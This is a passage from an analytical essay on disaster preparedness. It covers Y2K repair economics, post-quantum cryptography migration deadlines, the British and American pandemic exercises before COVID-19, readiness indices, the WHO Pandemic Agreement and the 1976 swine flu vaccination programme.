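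Both sides can be right, because checking first is worthwhile for some machines and not for others. It is worthwhile when p × D is greater than C, where p is the chance of a fault, D is the damage the fault would do before anyone fixed it, and C is the cost of checking. Kraft's result puts p at about 0.36%, so a $100 check of a controller would be worthwhile only where a failure would cost more than about $28,000. That rules out office microwaves, which some Y2K programmes did check, but not a machine that cooks food for thousands of people.

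Fixing systems only after they fail also assumes that somebody notices the failure. From January 2000 a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The system kept running despite the error, and a health visitor in Yorkshire eventually noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

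Quiggin wanted critical systems repaired vigorously, and Thomas accepts that suppliers exaggerated the threat, so they disagree mostly about how many systems were critical. The evidence supports the work on power, finance, hospitals and defence, but gives much less support to checking every device in every office, especially late in 1999, when the test results had come in.

### Evidence that could settle it

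The preparedness paradox helps explain why 1 January 2000 changed so few minds, since the night would have been quiet whether the faults had been repaired or had been harmless all along. People who had repaired their systems had no reason to publish the faults they found, and companies that had failures corrected them and carried on. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had found some in many of them. Young summed up the project manager's position as no glory for success and all the blame for failure, and anyone who pays for prevention faces the same problem politically.

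Italy's quiet January is stronger evidence that the unrepaired fault was trivial if Italy had really done little repair. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose somebody thought beforehand that the fault was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that a quiet January was 95% likely if it was trivial. If the fault was serious and Italy had done little, quiet might have been only 30% likely. Seeing it would then cut the probability of a serious fault from 50% to 24%, because 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95) = 0.24. But if multinationals and shared patches had already protected Italy, quiet might have been 80% likely even with a serious fault, and the probability would fall only to 46%.

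Researchers could have measured the effect of the repairs in 2000 by matching hospitals or firms with similar equipment, some repaired and some not, and counting failures in both groups by the same rules. Better still, they could have run saved copies of unrepaired systems past midnight in a laboratory. Many companies had in effect done this when they set their clocks forward, and their test records would have shown how many faults stopped a service and how many only printed the wrong date. Such tests could not have shown whether thousands of simultaneous failures would spread from one company to another, which was the worst fear.

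Nobody did a study of this kind. Australia's official account of a programme costing an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin concluded that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### Replacing the world's encryption without a known date

In 2026 organisations face a similar repair without knowing the deadline. Much of the internet relies on public-key encryption such as RSA, which is safe because ordinary computers cannot factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could, though nobody has built one. Cryptographers have designed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that should resist such a computer.

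Moving to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) resembles the Y2K work because organisations must find every place where they use the old algorithms, rank them, replace them, test the result and coordinate with everyone they exchange data with. In *PQC migration roadmap unveiled*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives organisations until 2028 to identify what needs upgrading, until 2031 to make the high-priority changes and until 2035 to finish.

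Governments have had to set their own deadlines for replacing cryptography that quantum computers could break. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures in those systems by 2031, and to finish everything by 2035. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, will disallow the vulnerable algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

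For some secrets, the deadline for replacing today's encryption has already passed, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If a hospital uses the old encryption in 2034 to send records that must stay private for 20 years, a quantum computer built in 2050 would still expose them. Y2K faults did no such damage in advance, so a repair finished on 31 December 1999 was as good as one finished in 1997.

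The uncertainty about the date became more pressing on 30 November, when the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by one of its models, on the kind of mathematics that underlies the new standards. The NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the change (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

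On 3 December NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and put high-risk systems first. The same day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery in the American warning was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, he says the British deadlines "aren't optional", in response to people who treat them that way.

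Y2K coordinators never had to say that, because everyone could see the date on a calendar. A government can postpone the 2035 deadline, and a manager with a tight budget can hope that it will.

Secrecy is the other large difference. The American disclosure law encouraged companies to publish lists of their faults, and late starters depended on those lists. Publishing a date error helped the people repairing it and almost no one else, whereas publishing a weakness in a cipher also helps attackers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the government will not say which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. There is good reason for some silence while replacements are incomplete, but an organisation cannot fix its weakest systems first if it doesn't know which they are. The NSA has partly worked around this by publishing a list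 of unapproved methods for operators to find and remove, without stating that anyone had broken them.

Engineers also cannot set a clock forward to test the new encryption against a future attack. They can check that a system has stopped using the old algorithms, but the replacements might have undiscovered weaknesses. The NCSC therefore wants organisations to build in cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system (*Cryptographic agility*, 2026). Martyn Thomas had drawn a similar lesson from Y2K, that date handling would have been easy to change if programmers had kept it in one place, but most had not.

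According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and people whose devices update automatically will get the rest of the change without doing anything. Older equipment will be harder to change because some of it cannot be updated. The NSA has warned that organisations which keep buying hardware without the new protection may have to replace it later at considerable cost.

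## Plans, exercises and scores: pandemic preparation before COVID-19

Health officials cannot test hospitals against a real pandemic in advance, the way engineers tested computers for the Year 2000 problem by setting their clocks forward. Instead, they write a plan, rehearse it against an invented outbreak and fix the faults they find. Britain and the United States both held large pandemic exercises in the four years before COVID-19, and participants found many of the weaknesses that did harm in 2020. In both countries, most of the repairs were unfinished or had not begun when the virus arrived.

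### The influenza plan

The UK's only national pandemic plan dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that a new strain might make half the population ill and kill 2.5% of those people, or about 840,000 in a population of 67 million. It called on public services to be ready for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths within 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the three worst weeks.

They did not expect to prevent many of these deaths. They thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus where it began or when it reached Britain, and they wanted healthy people to carry on with normal life for as long as possible. They did not plan for suppression, which means cutting contact between people so sharply that cases fall. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.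 Officials had believed that Britain was "ready for flu, ready for anything".

Flu was a poor model for a coronavirus because it spreads faster. It takes about three days on average to pass from one person to the next, and people often pass it on before they feel ill, so contact tracers rarely get ahead of it. Governments can stockpile drugs against flu, and manufacturers can adapt existing vaccines to a new strain within about six months. SARS spread more slowly and mostly from people who were already visibly ill. In 2003 health workers stopped it by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, without a vaccine or effective drug. COVID-19 was between the two. People without symptoms could spread it, but it took about five days to pass from one person to the next, which gave tracers a better chance than they have with flu.

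British officials knew what had worked against SARS, because the Health Protection Agency had recorded it in 2005, but they used those methods only for small outbreaks. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, the health service set up a programme for dangerous infections, with four new two-bed centres for airborne diseases. Staff in that programme traced and isolated contacts. The flu planners, who were preparing for millions of patients, did not. Nobody had planned for a disease that began with a few travellers and then infected millions.

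Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that planning for the wrong virus mattered less than assuming an outbreak could not be stopped. He had an interest in blaming the plan, since he had been responsible for it for 18 months. But he was probably right, because a country that doesn't expect to stop an outbreak prepares mainly for the sick and the dead instead of building laboratories and tracing teams, which are useful against many diseases.

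Nobody could have written a plan for COVID-19 itself. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, told the Inquiry that the available staff could not have written detailed economic plans for every possible emergency. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, agreed that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every disease, but argued that some general capabilities help against most of them. It makes sense to fund those capabilities first when the next disease is unknown.

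### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016 British health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, the coronavirus disease that had struck South Korea the year before. The scenario, called Exercise Alice, began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and discussed whether to isolate people at home, in hotels or at special sites. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned these actions. It partly carried out some of them, but did not finish the briefing paper or the quarantine comparison.

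Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was much larger. More than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part over three days. They acted out four meetings of the government's crisis committee during an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The scenario began in the seventh week, so the participants could not practise stopping the virus early.

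The exercise report, which listed 22 detailed lessons, concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", even one caused by the disease the government had planned for. Participants had relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a lot of support to take them.

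### What happened to the findings

In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May and a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu. They asked officials to consider telling non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of slowing a virus. These requests could have corrected the main errors in the 2011 plan. But according to Hallett, the ministers did not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus, and the officials who wrote the work plan two months later left out all three requests.

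A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to finish the work by early 2018. The ministers' committee never met again after February 2017, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Many of the weaknesses were much older than Cygnus:

| Weakness | Exercise that raised it | State when COVID-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
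| Contact tracing and quarantine | Shipshape (2003), Alice (2016) | Systems for small outbreaks only |
| Health checks at the border | Shipshape | Programme agreed in November 2019, unfinished |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and care homes | Shipshape, Cygnus (2016) | Planning unfinished |
| Lessons from South Korea | Alice | Briefing paper unfinished |
| Emergency legislation | Cygnus | Draft bill ready |
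| Managing very large numbers of deaths | Cygnus | Some work finished |

Officials drafted a bill, which needed few people and little money, but they did not build testing and tracing systems, which would have needed a lot of both.

Several officials told the Inquiry that the government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer also helped in 2020, because it had brought in about 15,000 extra staff and given the government a better understanding of its supply chains. Both points are partly true, but Yellowhammer cannot explain the whole delay. The official in charge of civil emergencies had warned in August 2017 that the Department of Health was not committing enough staff, and by April 2018 ministers had extended the deadline by a year.

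Secrecy made this easier. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency partnerships had taken part in Cygnus, and the Local Government Association, which represents the councils responsible for much of social care, did not see the exercise's conclusions until another organisation went to court in 2020. The association did not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place. Hancock said he had found the flu board's existence reassuring, but nobody outside government could grade its work. When American agencies fell behind on Year 2000 repairs, a congressman published their grades every quarter.

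Experience had also made the threat seem smaller. The 2009 pandemic was so mild that Britain left many of its stockpiled vaccines and masks unused, and Hallett thinks this created a false sense of security. American officials had learned the risks of overreacting in 1976, when they vaccinated some 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

### What the Inquiry found and recommended

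Hallett wrote that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises. That is very likely true for hospitals and care homes. It is less clear for testing, because acting on all 22 lessons of Cygnus would have given Britain a better flu plan but no system for large-scale testing and tracing. The unfinished work from Alice was more relevant to COVID-19, although its participants had considered only 50 cases.

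The Inquiry's sixth report, in October 2026, found that governments had treated the protection of social care as an "afterthought" while they concentrated on hospitals. It also found that the "protective ring" ministers claimed to have put around care homes did not exist until mid-April 2020, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. The Inquiry blamed part of the harm on poor local planning (Ford, 2026, *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*). Participants in Cygnus had warned about moving hospital patients into social care more than three years before the pandemic.

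The fifth report, published in July 2026, covered buying equipment in an emergency. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026), it criticised both the billions wasted on protective equipment and a "misguided" priority lane for some would-be suppliers. The report recommended keeping a pool of officials trained in emergency buying.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a public report on each exercise within three months, and a plan within six months that names who will fix each problem. It also recommended that outsiders challenge the government's planning and that an independent body assess its readiness. The government held Exercise Pegasus, a large national pandemic exercise, in autumn 2025, and the Cabinet Office now has a public dashboard on its progress with the recommendations. Outsiders can therefore see when fixes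 are late, which they could not do after Exercise Cygnus, but the government can still decide not to fund them.

### Crimson Contagion and the American failures

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists brought a new strain of influenza back from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. Officials from federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals and local health departments responded to a forecast of 110 million people ill and 586,000 dead. The country's COVID-19 deaths passed 586,000 in May 2021.

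A draft report in October 2019 found that federal agencies did not agree on who was in charge, that the health department lacked clear legal powers and money for the response, and that American factories could not make enough masks, needles and other supplies. *The New York Times* published these findings in March 2020, when hospitals were already running short of masks. British ministers had more than three years to act on Cygnus, while American officials had about three months between the draft report and the country's first COVID-19 case. But the mask shortage was not a new problem in 2019. The government had released about 85 million tight-fitting N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them, and the stockpile's managers spent much of their budget on defences against bioterrorism, such as anthrax vaccine. In early March 2020 the health department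 said the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a full pandemic.

The testing failure had a different cause. On 4 February 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised a COVID-19 test developed by the CDC. The test looked for three stretches of the virus's genetic code, and within days many state laboratories found that one part gave positive results on samples with no virus in them. The CDC later traced the problem to contamination and a design flaw. Under the emergency rules, other laboratories needed the FDA's permission before they could use their own tests. The FDA took until 26 February to let laboratories ignore the faulty part, and until 29 February to let qualified laboratories start using their own tests while they applied for permission.

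This approach had worked with influenza. In 2009 the CDC began sending out a working test about two weeks after it identified the new strain, so officials had some reason to rely on it again. The rules were meant to keep bad tests out of use, but they left the country depending on a single test. When that test failed, the United States lost more than three weeks in which it could have found cases and traced their contacts.

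### Places that had learned from an earlier outbreak

In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS to South Korea, causing an outbreak of 186 cases and 38 deaths. After South Koreans criticised its slow response, the government built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories, and changed the law so that regulators could quickly approve new tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases of COVID-19, officials asked medical companies to develop tests, and approved the first a week later. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than a quarter of a million people, several times as many as the United States, which has more than six times South Korea's population.

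Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS in 2003 and created a permanent command centre for epidemics the following year. On 31 December 2019, the day news of the Wuhan outbreak spread abroad, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from the city. They restricted travel early, traced contacts within days and quarantined them. In 2020 Taiwan recorded fewer than one COVID-19 death per million people and South Korea about 17, compared with more than 1,000 in the UK. Taiwan and South Korea both had large Omicron outbreaks in 2022, but by then most people there had been able to get a vaccine.

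Hallett reports evidence that governments in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure, a belief they had tested in a real outbreak. That experience gave them a reason to maintain the infrastructure, whereas British officials had only the recommendations of an exercise.

Experience of SARS did not by itself prepare a country for COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which then created a national public health agency. Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that the agency had not been adequately prepared for COVID-19 and had not fully updated and tested its plans. Canadian officials had let their early-warning system for outbreaks decline as SARS receded into the past. South Korea had less time to forget, since its MERS outbreak came only five years before COVID-19, but Taiwan kept its defences ready for much longer, so the lessons of an outbreak are not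 always lost that quickly. Taiwan and South Korea could also control their borders more easily than most countries, since Taiwan is an island and almost nobody crosses South Korea's only land border.

### Scoring countries for readiness

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, published the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public information to give 195 countries scores out of 100 for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, for their health systems, for following international rules, and for political and social conditions. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. New Zealand, which would have very few COVID-19 deaths, came 35th, and Taiwan was not included.

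*Global Health Security Index Scores are associated with Covid-19 Pandemic Health* (Boyd, Baker and Wilson, 2024) reviews the first studies to compare these scores with COVID-19 deaths. Several found that countries with higher scores had more recorded cases and deaths per person, and one found that the index had no explanatory power. Part of the reason was that well-prepared countries test more people and count more deaths. They also tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

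Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They replaced recorded COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what a normal period would bring. Then they worked out how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died at the American rate:

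ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × number of people)

Suppose the American rate is 100 deaths per 100,000 people under 65 and 1,300 per 100,000 people aged 65 or over. Two countries each have 10 million people and 20,000 excess deaths. In the first, 5% of people are 65 or over, so the expected number of deaths is 9,500 + 6,500 = 16,000 and the ratio is 1.25. In the second, 20% are 65 or over, so the expected number is 8,000 + 26,000 = 34,000 and the ratio is 0.59. The two countries have the same death rate, but the second has done much better given the age of its population.

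Before the age correction, higher scores were associated with slightly more excess deaths, but the correlation of 0.11 could have been due to chance. After the correction, it was −0.39. Adjusting for national income, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. Using death rates from any of 21 other countries as the standard barely changed the ratios. Even after the correction, the United States, which ranked first on the index, had a higher ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study.

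The main result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths the researchers used. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so statisticians have to model them. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. For countries scoring below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two models rely too much on official COVID-19 counts, which miss many deaths in those countries. They may be right, but the study shows a benefit from preparation only if IHME's estimates are more accurate for the countries with the least data. Several of the researchers worked for the organisation that helps produce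 the index.

Of the index's separate marks, the one for government effectiveness, which is not specific to health, had the strongest correlation, at −0.60. The mark for exercising response plans had a weak correlation of −0.12, which could easily be chance. That does not show that exercises are useless. Public records can show that a country held an exercise, but they rarely show whether anybody fixed the problems it found, which mattered a great deal in the case of Cygnus.

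Boyd and colleagues thought islands were distorting the comparison, so they analysed 49 island and 145 non-island jurisdictions separately. Among the non-islands, score and age-adjusted excess deaths had a correlation of −0.53, and a score 5 points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Higher-scoring non-islands also had better economic growth in 2020 and 2021. Among the islands, they found no clear relationship. Islands scored lower on average (35 against 40) but had about 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many of them closed their borders.

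The index gave countries better marks if they had not restricted trade and travel because of disease. Boyd and colleagues cite an analysis in which countries with better marks on this measure had worse COVID-19 outcomes. The index's designers had good reason to discourage restrictions, since a country that expects to lose its trade may hide an outbreak. But they underrated border controls as a way to keep a new virus out, as did the British plan.

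Dividing the countries did not settle the dispute about the data, because Boyd and colleagues took their death estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates. Neither study can show that better preparation caused fewer deaths, since a government's competence may explain both its high score and its good response. Ledesma and colleagues accept that the index was "not intended to serve as a predictive model" and describe it as an inventory of resources and plans. It is useful for finding gaps, such as a country with no epidemiologists, but less useful for judging whether a well-resourced government is ready. Scoring countries on AI governance is even harder, because there has been no comparable catastrophe to check the scores against.

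### A treaty without its annex

On 20 May 2025 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, the first treaty of its kind. It is not yet in force, though WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and 60 must then ratify it.

Under the annex, countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and drugs available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries want a firm promise because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

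Negotiators had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026 but now aim to put it before the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September, one of the agreement's architects warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That month governments still disagreed about what a country must do when it finds a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and which pathogens to include (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026). They had not settled whether to leave out influenza, for which the WHO has had a separate sharing system since 2011.

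The latest round of talks ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both halves of the bargain, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so unless its policy changes, it will be outside the arrangement even if the members finish in May.

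The governments that wrote the Vienna Convention on ozone in 1985 also postponed the hardest question, but they could bring the convention into force without answering it. The pandemic negotiators made their whole agreement wait for the annex. This gives poorer countries more leverage, since rich countries cannot get the parts they want before the annex is finished. It also delays the agreement's less disputed duties, such as improving surveillance and national plans.

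## False alarms and the politics of prevention

Before COVID-19, Britain and the United States left many improvements to their pandemic preparations unfinished. In 1976 the US government made the opposite mistake when it tried to vaccinate its whole population against an influenza pandemic that never came. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme, and the vaccine probably harmed a few hundred. A government that acts on theory-based estimates will sometimes be wrong, and the harm from a mistake depends partly on how much the government commits to at the start.

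### The Fort Dix cases

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC found swine flu in samples from him and three others. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official study for the next administration's health secretary, reconstructed what followed.

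Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. That virus had not spread widely among people since the 1920s, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Blood tests suggested up to 500 recruits had caught the new virus, which meant it could pass from person to person. But only 13 men were known to have fallen ill, and investigators found no similar outbreak anywhere else.

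The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. The agency's director was still David Sencer, who had chaired the lunar quarantine committee. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Sencer then wrote a memo proposing that the government buy enough for everyone and aim to vaccinate them within three months, at a cost of $134 million. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the programme with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, beside him. Congress approved the money within three weeks.

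### From the announcement to the suspension

The planners had ordered only one dose per person, but trials in June showed that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers.

Then insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers. Two years earlier, an appeal court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after a vaccination. The insurers worried less about awards like that than about the cost of fighting the many claims that could follow 200 million injections. They had no past cases to help them estimate the number of claims, so they could not set a price. The manufacturers kept the vaccine in bulk and would not bottle it.

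Congress was reluctant to help until August, when a mysterious respiratory disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days doctors thought it might be swine flu. The CDC ruled that out on 5 August, but the scare had pushed a liability bill forward, and Ford signed it a week later. Anyone who claimed the vaccine had injured them would now file a claim against the federal government, which could try to recover any damages it paid from a negligent manufacturer.

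Vaccination began on 1 October, about three months late. Within two weeks, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after their injections at a clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. The CDC had expected some coincidental deaths among so many old people but had not prepared the states or the press for them.

In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. The CDC's data suggested that vaccination had made the syndrome eleven times more likely, with a risk of about 1 in 105,000 of developing it and 1 in 2 million of dying from it. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would cause about 380 cases and 20 deaths. These risks would have seemed small during a deadly pandemic, but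 by December doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

### Where the decision went wrong

Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government could reasonably have started making vaccine. They mainly criticise Sencer's memo for combining that decision with others that could have waited. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so they needed an answer within about two weeks. Vaccinations could not begin before the summer, but the memo presented production and mass vaccination as a single choice, "go or no go". Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice.

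Officials also never settled what evidence would make them change the plan. At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at what point they should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said a pandemic was still possible and its probability was unknown. This was true, but no new case had appeared for months, and most specialists had privately lowered their estimates. Because officials had never put a number on the probability, they could not show the president that it had fallen.

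The danger sounded more certain each time an official described it. Most of the advisers had privately put the chance that the virus would spread at 2–20%, and few of them expected it to be as severe as in 1918. Someone who gave a 2% chance to its spreading, and a 2% chance to its being that severe if it did, would have put the chance of another 1918 at 1 in 2,500. Sencer's memo to his superiors called the spread of the virus a "strong possibility". After meeting Sencer, David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year.

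There was also little evidence that a pandemic was due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had written that pandemics came every eleven years, but the three he cited, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, give only two intervals.

Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts for probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give probabilities, which they considered unscientific. If experts will not give a probability, officials can still ask, as Alexander did, what evidence would change the plan.

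### The case for the programme

Sencer and Millar (2006) defend what they did in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Donald Millar had run the programme at the CDC. They argue that in the spring of 1976 a new virus could pass between people, most of the population had no immunity, and manufacturers had time to make much more vaccine than in earlier pandemics. They add that influenza vaccines had a long record of safety, and that the military version had included a related strain.

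That record was not perfect, because medical journals already contained reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance for side effects, expected some nervous system complications and thought this syndrome a likely one, but he did not know how often it would occur. The 1976 trials, with only thousands of people, were too small to show this. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 315,000 people without a single case to rule out a risk of 1 in 105,000. Sencer and Millar also think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They put the cost of the programme at $137 million, far less than a severe pandemic would cost.

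Their account is less reliable on how they presented the danger. They recall that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but Sencer's memo listed as its second fact that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918–19. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, and that Ford's public role was a mistake because it made the programme look political.

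The main disagreement was whether a stockpiled vaccine could be used in time. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection. CDC staff expected a pandemic to cover the country in less than two months, while vaccinating everyone would take two or three months, so they believed a stockpile would protect people too late. Alexander replied that the 1918 virus had given a longer warning before its first severe wave. Some state officials later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their people within two months in a real emergency. Neither side could test its claim. But the insurance dispute delayed the start of vaccination until October, so officials could have waited until September to decide without losing time.

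The programme also damaged the CDC's reputation. Sencer lost his job in February 1977, partly because of swine flu. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that when the agency next warned of a new danger, people would accuse it of crying wolf.

### When a staged response costs less

In a staged response, institutions commit to the urgent steps first and set a date for deciding on the rest. Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009), in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, describe the choice early in an epidemic as weighing a small but nearly certain harm from intervening against an uncertain harm from the disease. A rough calculation shows when it is better to split the decision.

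The 1976 budget allowed about $100 million for making the vaccine and $35 million for everything else, which this example treats as the cost of giving it. The other figures are invented. Suppose that side effects, lawsuits and lost trust cost another $100 million whenever the government vaccinates everyone. A pandemic would cost $5 billion with no vaccine, $2 billion if people were vaccinated in advance, and $2.5 billion if vaccination started only after new outbreaks. If p is the chance of a pandemic, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

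- Full action, which means making the vaccine and giving it to everyone: 235 + 2,000p
- A staged response, which means making the vaccine now and giving it only if a review in September finds that the virus is spreading: 100 + 135p + 2,500p
- Waiting, which means making no vaccine unless the virus returns, when it would be too late: 5,000p

| Chance of a pandemic | Full action | Staged response | Waiting |
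|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $275 million | $153 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $435 million | $364 million | $500 million |
| 30% | $835 million | $891 million | $1,500 million |

With these figures, the staged response is cheapest when the chance of a pandemic is between about 4% and 21%, which covers most of the range the advisers had in mind.

The answer depends heavily on the cost of delay. The staged response beats full action when the expected saving from not vaccinating needlessly, 135 × (1 − p), exceeds the expected cost of starting late, 500 × p. If a pandemic were ten times as costly, delay would cost ten times as much, and full action would be cheaper whenever the chance of a pandemic was above about 2.6%. Someone who seriously feared another 1918 could therefore reasonably choose to vaccinate early. But if vaccination could not start before October in any case, the review would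 cause no delay, and the staged response would never be worse than full action.

Other countries came closer to a staged response. Britain planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. The Montreal Protocol also let governments start with modest limits and tighten them as evidence arrived.

Sencer had a political reason to avoid a stockpile. A colleague warned him that if people died, critics would complain that officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a trigger for releasing the vaccine that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. If officials publish the trigger in advance, they can explain why the vaccine is in storage and when they would release it.

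A staged response works only if people can detect the danger before it does most of its harm. They usually can with influenza, because it breaks out in one place before it spreads to others. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, there would have been no time for a second decision.

### What voters reward

In March 1976, Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to justify the money. The political incentives are different when there is no alarm.

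Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. They tracked changes within each county over time and allowed for national swings, disaster damage and the incumbent party's previous vote. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

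Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents:

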